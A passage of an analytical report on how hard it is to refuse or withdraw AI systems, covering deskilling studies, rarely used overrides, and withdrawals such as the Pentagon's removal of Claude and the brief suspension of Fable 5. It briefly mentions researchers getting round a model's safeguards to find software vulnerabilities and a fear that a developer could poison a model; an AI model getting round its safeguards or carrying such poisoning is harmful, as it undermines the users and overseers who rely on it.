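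They caution that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its predicted thresholds or its two stable outcomes. Even for the decay rates, the evidence is thin. They calculated each occupation's rate from a single measured decline over one period, so the model was bound to fit.

Huang and Vishnoi's equations give another reason to doubt that a quota is enough by itself. If people delegate 80% of their tasks and forget twice as fast as they learn, skill settles at 0.11. If they forget a tenth as fast as they learn, it settles at 0.71. The right quota depends on the task, so an organisation would have to find it by testing its staff.

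The productivity lost on AI-free days also varies. Park and colleagues put it at about 20%, but in the benefits office it would be 90%, because a caseworker who checks 200 drafts a week can decide only 20 claims unaided. Keeping one day in five free of AI would mean employing 19 caseworkers instead of 15 to handle the same 3,000 claims a week, at an extra £160,000 a year. That is much less than the £1.8 million for a reserve of 45. The AI-free days might keep the 19 in practice, but they could still decide only 380 claims a week without the system.

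### Measured losses

The best-known measurement of lost skill in a working profession comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and had begun to use AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the study covered several centres and found that after some months of routine AI use, the doctors detected adenomas less often in examinations without AI. Park and colleagues report a relative fall of 21%, across 19 doctors and after 12 weeks. After such a fall, a doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would find them in about 24.

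This study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. It also included only nineteen doctors. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have got used to the AI's prompts and begun to look less carefully. The difference matters for refusal because careless looking might improve within days of switching the AI off, but lost skill would take longer to return. Following the same doctors through several months without AI would help to tell the two apart.

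Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with high school mathematics students. According to Park and colleagues, after four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students without it. A version that gave hints but no answers removed the loss. These students were still learning the material, so the result mainly concerns skills that people never acquire, whereas the endoscopists lost skills they already had. In an organisation that relies on AI, experienced staff could lose their skills and new staff could fail to learn to work unaided.

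Park and colleagues write that the students given hints "recovered fully", and they treat this as preliminary support for their theory of recovery. But by their own account the hints prevented the decline, so these students had nothing to recover from. Frigerio and colleagues are more careful in discussing randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026). In those experiments, AI help with mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension improved people's work while they had it, but could make their unaided work worse afterwards. Frigerio and colleagues conclude that such short experiments do not establish lasting loss.

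Margondai and colleagues cite older memory research showing that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, and they expect the same of skills lost to AI. But they worry that the skill will be missing at the moment someone needs it. For example, a pilot whose automation fails in flight has no time to retrain before taking over.

The benefits office has more time, and lost skill is a smaller problem there than missing staff. Even if all 15 caseworkers had lost all their skill, that would add only 300 claims to a weekly shortfall of 2,700. If they relearned at the speed in Lambiotte's illustration, they would fall a total of 1,500 claims behind before recovering. But the same caseworkers would also have to train 135 recruits, which they could hardly do if they had forgotten the job themselves.

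Margondai and colleagues predict that unaided performance will hold up for a while and then drop sharply, rather than decline steadily. They point out that an average could hide this. If caseworkers reach the drop at different times, the office's average will decline gradually even though each person's performance falls suddenly. A test for skill loss therefore needs repeated scores for each person.

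### Unable or unwilling?

Staff who ask to keep an AI system may have lost the skill to work without it, or they may just prefer it. Margondai and colleagues use the term "preference inversion" only for people who want to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and deny or play down the loss. Someone who prefers AI but can still do the work, or who knows what they have given up, is making an ordinary choice about efficiency.

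The office could separate these cases by asking each caseworker how many claims they expect to decide in a week without AI, and then having them do it. A caseworker who predicts 20 and manages 20 has lost no skill, even if she dislikes working that way. One who predicts 8 and manages 8 has lost skill and knows it. One who predicts 20 and manages 8 has lost skill without knowing it. This last case is the most dangerous to an organisation, because managers will probably rely on her estimate when they decide whether they can refuse the system.

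A strong preference for working with AI can still make refusal impractical. If half the caseworkers would resign rather than go back to writing decisions by hand, the office would lose half the staff it would rely on without AI, even though all of them could do the job. Better pay or a shorter queue might persuade them to stay, whereas staff who had lost the skill would need training.

Staff preferences can also work against measures meant to protect skill. Margondai and colleagues suggest that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which gives them practice on every case and leaves a record of how well they do unaided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar designs and found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions, but thought the designs took more effort and liked them less. Those results concern mistakes within a single session. Margondai and colleagues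 acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any such design prevents long-term loss of skill.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Worries about lost skills go back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Later generations said much the same about printing and calculators. Most of them lost some ability to memorise or do long division but were better off overall. On this view, an office that lets its caseworkers forget how to draft decisions is doing what earlier offices did with shorthand.

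Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from writing and calculators in three ways. First, those tools each replaced one narrow function, whereas AI can replace judgement itself. Second, commercial AI products often aim to keep people using them. Third, many products learn about their users while the users practise less. The first difference is the most relevant to refusal. A clerk with a broken calculator can borrow another and still tell whether the answer looks right, but a caseworker who can no longer judge eligibility has nothing to check a second AI system against. The other two differences apply only to some products. The third, for example, does not apply to a system that keeps no record of its users.

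Another version of the objection is that AI frees people to become better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a model where people have two skills and a fixed amount of time. When AI took over one skill and people spent the time they saved on the other, their total capability rose slightly. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. The collapse follows from the assumption that people stop practising whatever AI can do, but chess players still practise even though computers have beaten the best of them for decades.

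Which skills an organisation can safely lose depends on which refusals it wants to keep open. If the benefits office only needs to be able to switch suppliers, its caseworkers can forget how to format a decision letter, because any rival system will do it. If it wants to be able to work without AI when a court forbids it, enough caseworkers, though not all, must still be able to decide a claim from the file. Twenty who decide claims by hand every week may be more use than a hundred who each remember a little.

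Unaided practice can also harm the people whose cases staff practise on. If a detection system finds cancers that doctors miss, a patient examined without it on a practice day runs a higher risk so that the hospital can stay independent of the system. Staff can avoid this harm by practising on past cases. Caseworkers can decide closed claims again and compare their answers with the originals, and doctors can review recorded examinations. This would keep up their judgement, but it would not show whether the whole office could cope without the system.

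## Why do staff and members of the public rarely use a right to refuse?

People can often refuse an AI system in individual cases while it stays in use. In the benefits office, a caseworker may reject a draft decision, and a claimant may ask for a person to decide instead. In most of the settings researchers and reporters have examined, few people refuse. Refusing takes time or carries a risk, and some people never learn they have the choice.

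### Time and paperwork

Each caseworker in the benefits office checks 200 drafts in a 40-hour week, or one every 12 minutes. Deciding a claim unaided takes two hours, so a caseworker who checks a draft, rejects it and decides the claim herself spends as long as she would checking eleven drafts.

| Share of drafts rejected | Cases per caseworker per week | Caseworkers needed for 3,000 claims a week |
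|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 15 |
| 1% | 182 | 17 |
| 5% | 133 | 23 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 |

The office has 15 caseworkers, and if they reject even one draft in a hundred, it falls behind by about 270 claims a week. Some corrections would be quicker, because a caseworker might only need to change one figure. But the office planned its staffing as if no drafts would be rejected, so caseworkers have no time to recheck doubtful claims thoroughly, even though they have the authority to reject any draft.

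Counsellors in Poland's job centres were also short of time. In 2014 the government gave them a scoring algorithm, far simpler than today's AI models, which sorted unemployed people into three groups. The counsellor interviewed each person and picked the closest answers from a list, and the software combined these with data on file, such as age and length of unemployment. It put about a third of people in the lowest group, which shut them out of most job programmes.

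Counsellors were free to change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases. There were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question.

Changing a result also meant more paperwork than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded her that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect later. A log of overrides is useful, but it discourages staff from overriding results if only those who disagree have to explain themselves. An office could reduce this problem by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where staff accept the result.

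### Blame

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the same system, reports that counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar fear: people who oversee automated systems may hold back from overriding them because the system might turn out to have been right.

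Suppose a caseworker rejects an AI draft refusing a claim, and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster. Anyone reading the file can see that she overruled the system when it was right. If she instead signs a draft that wrongly refuses an honest claimant, she has made the same mistake as the software, and probably the same one her colleagues would have made.

Signing may not protect her either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. If the office punished caseworkers for every bad draft they signed, they would have a stronger reason to reject drafts, but still only 12 minutes to find the mistakes.

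### Targets and orders to use AI

Managers can discourage overrides without forbidding them, by setting a target that depends on the system's output. naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for health insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and predicts when the patient will be ready to leave. Case managers can recommend a longer stay, but one of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

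Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for case managers. In 2022, their patients' stays had to be within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%, measured across all of a case manager's patients rather than for each one.

One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each of them, their stays would total 459 days, and the 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days. One patient who caught pneumonia could use up the margin for all 27, unless others left early.

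Former case managers told the reporters that missing the target could get them disciplined. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. The case managers also said that most of their requests for longer stays failed, which gave them another reason not to ask.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It says that medical directors decide on coverage using the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme, and that it does not encourage staff to use the tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several measures and that supervisors looked into why staff missed it. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how it affected decisions comes from a handful of former employees, so nobody outside the company can say how many recommendations the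 target suppressed.

Some employers have made AI use a condition of the job. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline.

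Neither company told its staff to accept whatever the tools produce, so a programmer can use an AI tool every day and still rewrite much of its code. The Shopify memo also required teams that wanted more people to show first why AI could not do the work, which makes it harder to build up a fallback. Amazon has reportedly strengthened review by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes from less experienced colleagues. But this gives the senior engineers more to check, and they could end up as short of time as the caseworkers.

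### Automation bias

Deadlines, blame and targets put pressure on people not to refuse, even when they already suspect a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, can keep them from suspecting one at all.

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The Straits Times reports an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

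The bias appears in experiments like these without a growing backlog or a manager's target, so removing such pressures would probably not remove it. The EDPS suggests showing staff how confident the system is in each answer and training them in its weaknesses. It also advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat and supervise the system as if it made the decisions alone. Under that advice, the benefits office would not count a caseworker's signature as a safeguard until it had evidence that caseworkers catch errors.

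### When the public can refuse but doesn't

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses cameras at more than 250 airports to compare travellers' faces with their identity documents. Under its policy, anyone may decline the photo and have an officer check the document instead, without waiting longer or losing their place in the queue.

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. The TSA relies mainly on signs to tell people they can opt out, but 55% of respondents had not seen one, and almost none heard about the option from an officer.

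Of the 411 travellers who said whether they had asked to opt out, 174 had not asked. Of these, 83 did not know they could, 48 said the camera scanned them before they had the chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight gave none of these reasons. Of the 237 who did ask, 195 succeeded.

The Algorithmic Justice League, which ran the survey, wants the TSA to stop using face recognition, and it collected responses through a campaign that told travellers about their right to opt out. The respondents were probably much more aware of the right, and more opposed to the scans, than most passengers, so the share who asked to opt out is no guide to the general public. Yet even in this group, one in five did not know at the airport that they had a choice.

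Opting out could also be slow or frightening. In the survey, 27 travellers said that officers set them aside for extra manual screening, and one of them said the delay contributed to a missed flight. Others said that officers had wrongly told them the scan was mandatory, or that opting out would put them on a list. When one traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out, the officer checked their licence by hand without any fuss, but travellers cannot know beforehand how an officer will respond.

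Unlike airports, where officers can check a document, some clinics have nobody available to do the AI system's work. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Tanzania. Clinics use it because radiologists are scarce, and it can work in places that have none. Brown and Yamoah write that patients do not learn that an AI system has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a person to check it. They rely on published studies and guidance about these programmes, and note that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems.

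Telling these patients about the software would let them object, but the clinic would still have no radiologist to read their X-rays. A patient who refused might get no reading, which could be worse than an automated one. The clinic could make refusal practical for a few patients by sending their X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere, if it had a connection and could pay for the reading.

The choice may also come too late. Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home on the 17th day because an algorithm had predicted that she would need 16.6 days. Her appeal succeeded, but it took more than a year, and she had to spend her life savings in the meantime. Gloria Bent got two decisions to stop paying for her husband's care overturned, but a third came a few days after her second win, and she lost that one.

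Both families had a right to challenge the decision, and laws on automated decisions sometimes add a right to human review. But a ruling next year doesn't give a patient who needs care this week a practical way to refuse, and the insurer can wait far more easily than the patient.

### A parallel from India

Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, shows how a voluntary system can become hard to refuse as more services require it. It is a database of identity numbers linked to fingerprints and iris scans, not an AI system.

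The Indian government at first presented enrolment in Aadhaar, its biometric identity scheme, as voluntary, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. But a 2016 law allowed the government to require one for welfare benefits. In 2018 the court upheld that rule, though it struck down compulsory links to bank accounts and mobile phones. A middle-class family could then stay out of the scheme with some inconvenience, but a family that depended on subsidised grain might have to enrol to keep receiving it.

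*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, where people had to prove their identity through Aadhaar to collect food rations. Some people with a valid claim lost benefits, many of them because they failed to meet the new requirement, not because they refused it.

An AI system could become unavoidable in the same way, without anyone making it compulsory. An applicant who doesn't want to be screened by it can go elsewhere if only one landlord uses it. But if every landlord in the city does, she can't rent a home there without being screened, even though she still has the right to refuse.

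### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate may just mean that the system is usually right. Suppose the office's caseworkers reject 30 of 3,000 drafts in a week, or 1%, and all 30 were wrong. The log would show the same 30 overrides whether those were the only wrong drafts or the caseworkers missed another 270.

To tell the difference, the office could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of the accepted claims again without seeing the drafts. It could also seed errors, by placing drafts with known mistakes among the real ones, and count how many its caseworkers reject.

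A favourable reading of the Polish figures is that counsellors agreed with the algorithm most of the time and overrode it only for obvious mistakes. Almost half of them, 49.3%, had changed a result at least once, which means many knew how to do it and had been willing to.

Other evidence makes this unlikely. AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the algorithm fell short of basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to their analysis. The fact that counsellors accepted more than 99% of its results is therefore poor evidence that it works.

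The override rate also left out much of what counsellors did. They could influence the result through the answers they entered, and no log recorded this as disagreement. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, or make sure a homeless person was placed in the lowest group whatever the score.

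AlgorithmWatch adds that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's result was final, but in some cases staff adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. The 0.58% figure therefore understates counsellors' control over the system. But the unemployed people they interviewed could not see which boxes the counsellors ticked and had no way to appeal.

### People who override often

Some people do override algorithms. In 2011 the US state of Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and often did. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the reform led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

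Kentucky's judges and Poland's counsellors both had to give a reason for an override, so that requirement alone can't explain why the judges overrode so much more. The judges had more authority. A judge does not answer to a manager who counts departures from the score, and setting bail takes her about as long whether she follows the score or not. Fear of blame may also have encouraged judges to override. The public will probably blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but few people will notice if she detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

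Staff who do have supervisors can also be good at overriding wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some of the families that callers reported. The staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk. A Polish counsellor with five minutes and a fixed list of answers had much less information to judge from.

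Frequent overrides can make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that most of the bail judges they studied made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, though a minority did better. If the benefits office responded to a low override rate by ordering its caseworkers to reject at least 5% of drafts, many of the drafts they rejected could be correct.

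## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn?

Individuals rarely refuse an AI system's outputs, but governments and companies have sometimes withdrawn whole systems. The largest case so far is probably the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026, which took about seven months and happened during a war.

### Why the Pentagon removed Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff used Claude mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports. They reached it partly through the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir runs for the Pentagon to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Claude was not connected to any weapons. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI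 technology* reports that no other company's model was running on the classified systems when the Pentagon decided to remove Claude.

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. Defence officials also said the military must be free to use a tool it has bought for any lawful purpose without negotiating with the supplier, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the negotiations. SecurityWeek quotes him as wanting a "reliable, steady partner" for autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2026) reports his fear that a rogue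 developer could "poison" a model to make it useless to the military.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that crossing the company's two lines went against American values. He also said that if the Pentagon chose to leave, Anthropic would help it do so without disrupting operations.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used Claude six months to phase it out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in military work. No American company had received that label before. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military used Claude in the war.

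On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including nuclear weapons and missile defence systems. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products in Pentagon work. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists", and only if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk.

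The exemption made the order easier to carry out, because a commander who could not manage without Claude could ask to keep it. A count of the requests Davies granted would show where the Pentagon thought refusal was impractical.

### A right under dispute

The hospital and the benefits office had a secure right to refuse AI but lacked the means to exercise that right. The Pentagon had to defend its right in court while its staff were removing Claude.

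Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

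According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. This is an argument about dependence, because a supplier's restrictions do more harm the more the military relies on its model.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited. The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

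### Seven months of replacement

For a report carried by Military Times, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors while the orders were still spreading through the department. Many said they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it better than the alternatives. Some staff delayed because they were still using it to build automated workflows, while others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach a deal before the deadline.

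That official said that in some cases staff went back, at least for a time, to searching large datasets by hand without AI, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the shift wasteful but did not estimate how much slower the work became.

Replacing Claude inside other software was a bigger job. Palantir's Maven platform used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the platform. Developers elsewhere expected to lose the agents they had made to search data.

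Each replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months.

Staff had also learned Claude's weaknesses, and had to learn those of its replacement. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias at Georgetown University, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate workflows. An organisation that considers a replacement finished when the new software starts will overlook the higher risk while users relearn.

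In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

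That was 220 days after Trump's order and more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, but still much faster than Saunders had predicted. The Pentagon may have shortened its approvals, or most of the replacements may have been easier than the ones Saunders had in mind. The department may also have stopped using Claude in some places before an approved replacement was ready. Only this last possibility would mean a loss of service, and the announcement did not address it.

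Why the Pentagon missed the deadline is equally unclear. Reuters found some staff waiting for a political settlement, who could have moved faster, and others waiting for a security certificate, who could not. The extra weeks therefore do not measure how long the Pentagon was unable to stop using the AI.

### Conflicting accounts of the removal

The BBC spoke to contractors, former defence officials and others who know how the Pentagon uses AI, in a report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. These sources' description of September differs from Michael's, as reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

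| | Michael and the department | People who spoke to the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Claude in September | About 90% of the move was complete by 10 September | The department still used Claude in the last days of the month, including in operations against Iran |
| Maven | All of the Maven work had moved "months ago" | Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that quick removal would have been difficult |
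| The replacements | Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster | Officials had been concerned about moving to OpenAI and other tools |

The two accounts of Maven may be compatible. The BBC's sources described Claude's role in the platform but did not clearly say it was still there in late September, so Maven could have moved off Claude earlier while analysts kept using it elsewhere. Their claim that the department still used Claude widely is harder to reconcile with a move that was 90% complete three weeks earlier.

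Michael did not specify whether the figure referred to systems, users or tasks. If the Pentagon had 100 systems that used Claude and had moved 90 of them, the remaining ten could still have handled most of the work.

Neither side was neutral. Michael had led the negotiations and was defending the result. Several of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and contractors may have had business at stake or out-of-date information. The department issued its October statement only after the BBC had asked about continued use, which makes the sources' general claim that use lasted longer than officials had suggested more credible.

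Even the word "ceased" needs qualifying. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an account of the interview. His answer does not rule out other uses. MeriTalk reports that earlier in the year he had ruled out Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon but treated Mythos, its model with powerful hacking abilities, as a separate matter, calling it a "national security moment" for the whole government.

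### The Pentagon changed supplier and kept AI

Michael said the move had "been great". He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon should use several because any one might fall behind its rivals.

This would make it easier to refuse the next supplier, but it would not help the Pentagon work without AI, which the department never tried to do. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Trump's order, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. The Pentagon therefore refused only one supplier, and its fallback for most of the work was another company's model.

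The Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse AI for the whole task. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If he is right, the military had expanded its workload to match what AI could handle, as the ministry did with its benefits office. Analysts with Excel could not have kept up that pace. Montgomery did not address whether a thousand targets a day was the minimum acceptable service, which is a military and moral question.

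Some parts of the Pentagon became more committed to AI during the removal. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another official described using Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which does not connect to email or let users build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence that Claude is better than the models that replaced it. But it suggests that some officials now compare the work they do without AI, or with poor AI tools, to what AI can do elsewhere.

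Under the working definition, the Pentagon could not fully refuse Anthropic in practice by 27 August. By early October it could, for military work, if the service remained adequate. Michael's word is the only evidence that it did, because no independent body has published measurements of the accuracy or speed of intelligence analysis before, during and after the change.

### A model withdrawn after three days

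Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5.21pm on 12 June it received a government order to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several older and weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic wrote both notices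 about a restriction on its own product, so they are a better source for dates than for whether the order was justified.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an extra filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. It also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

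Throughout the suspension, customers could use every other Anthropic model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so few organisations could have dismissed staff, rebuilt software or promised customers faster service because of it. Most could go back to what they had used the week before. The partners with access to Mythos 5 had less choice, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities.

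The models' capabilities therefore explain little of the difference between Claude's seven months at the Pentagon and Fable 5's few hours. Fable 5 was the more powerful product, but its users did not yet depend on it, and its predecessor was still running. If Anthropic had retired its older models when it launched Fable 5, customers would have had to find another supplier that evening.

The case also shows a difficulty for any shutdown law that targets only some users. The government's order technically applied only to foreign access (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it had to withdraw the model from both.

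### GPT-4o and its users

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed older models, including GPT-4o, which had been available for about 15 months. Many users complained, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users immediately had a substitute that OpenAI considered better at most tasks. But it lacked the familiar style they had lost, so their complaints could not have been predicted by checking only whether it performed the same functions.

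Only OpenAI could run GPT-4o, so its users could not have kept it by themselves. Their complaints worked because there were many users and many of them were paying customers, but the withdrawal was postponed by only six months. A single hospital or benefits office that relied on one version of a model would have less influence.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have measured how one early withdrawal affected a large number of people. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. ChatGPT had been public for only four months and was much less capable than current systems.

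David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare software developers in Italy with developers in countries that had no ban. The first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users and reported that output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

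That figure came from one measure, the chance that a developer published a finished version of a program on a given day. The average chance was 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this version. It uses data on more than 36,000 users and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The new version found no significant effect on developers' overall output. Developers did close fewer issues, which are bug reports and other tasks, and their chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third.

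Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took time to detect, though they acknowledge that it may instead have been a distraction. They counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a rough measure.

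People who cite the 50% fall as evidence of the harm from banning AI are therefore relying on a result that its authors have since replaced. The later result doesn't prove that a ban is harmless either, because the study measures only what happened when one product became inconvenient to use for a week. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and could reach Claude or Google's Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, also jumped after the ban, so some people probably kept using ChatGPT.

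### What happens when a chatbot goes down

Outages give researchers another way to study withdrawal. Users don't choose when a chatbot fails, so a change in their behaviour during an outage probably comes from losing it. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to interpret the news.

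This is good evidence that people relied on ChatGPT for a task, but not that they could not do without it. An investor who expects the service back by the afternoon may put off reading a company's results, but would read them unaided if the outage lasted a month. Short outages also don't reveal problems that build up slowly, such as the benefits office's growing queue. But people may not yet have found a substitute during a brief outage, so its effects may look worse than those of a permanent withdrawal would after a few weeks.

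### OpenAI's pause

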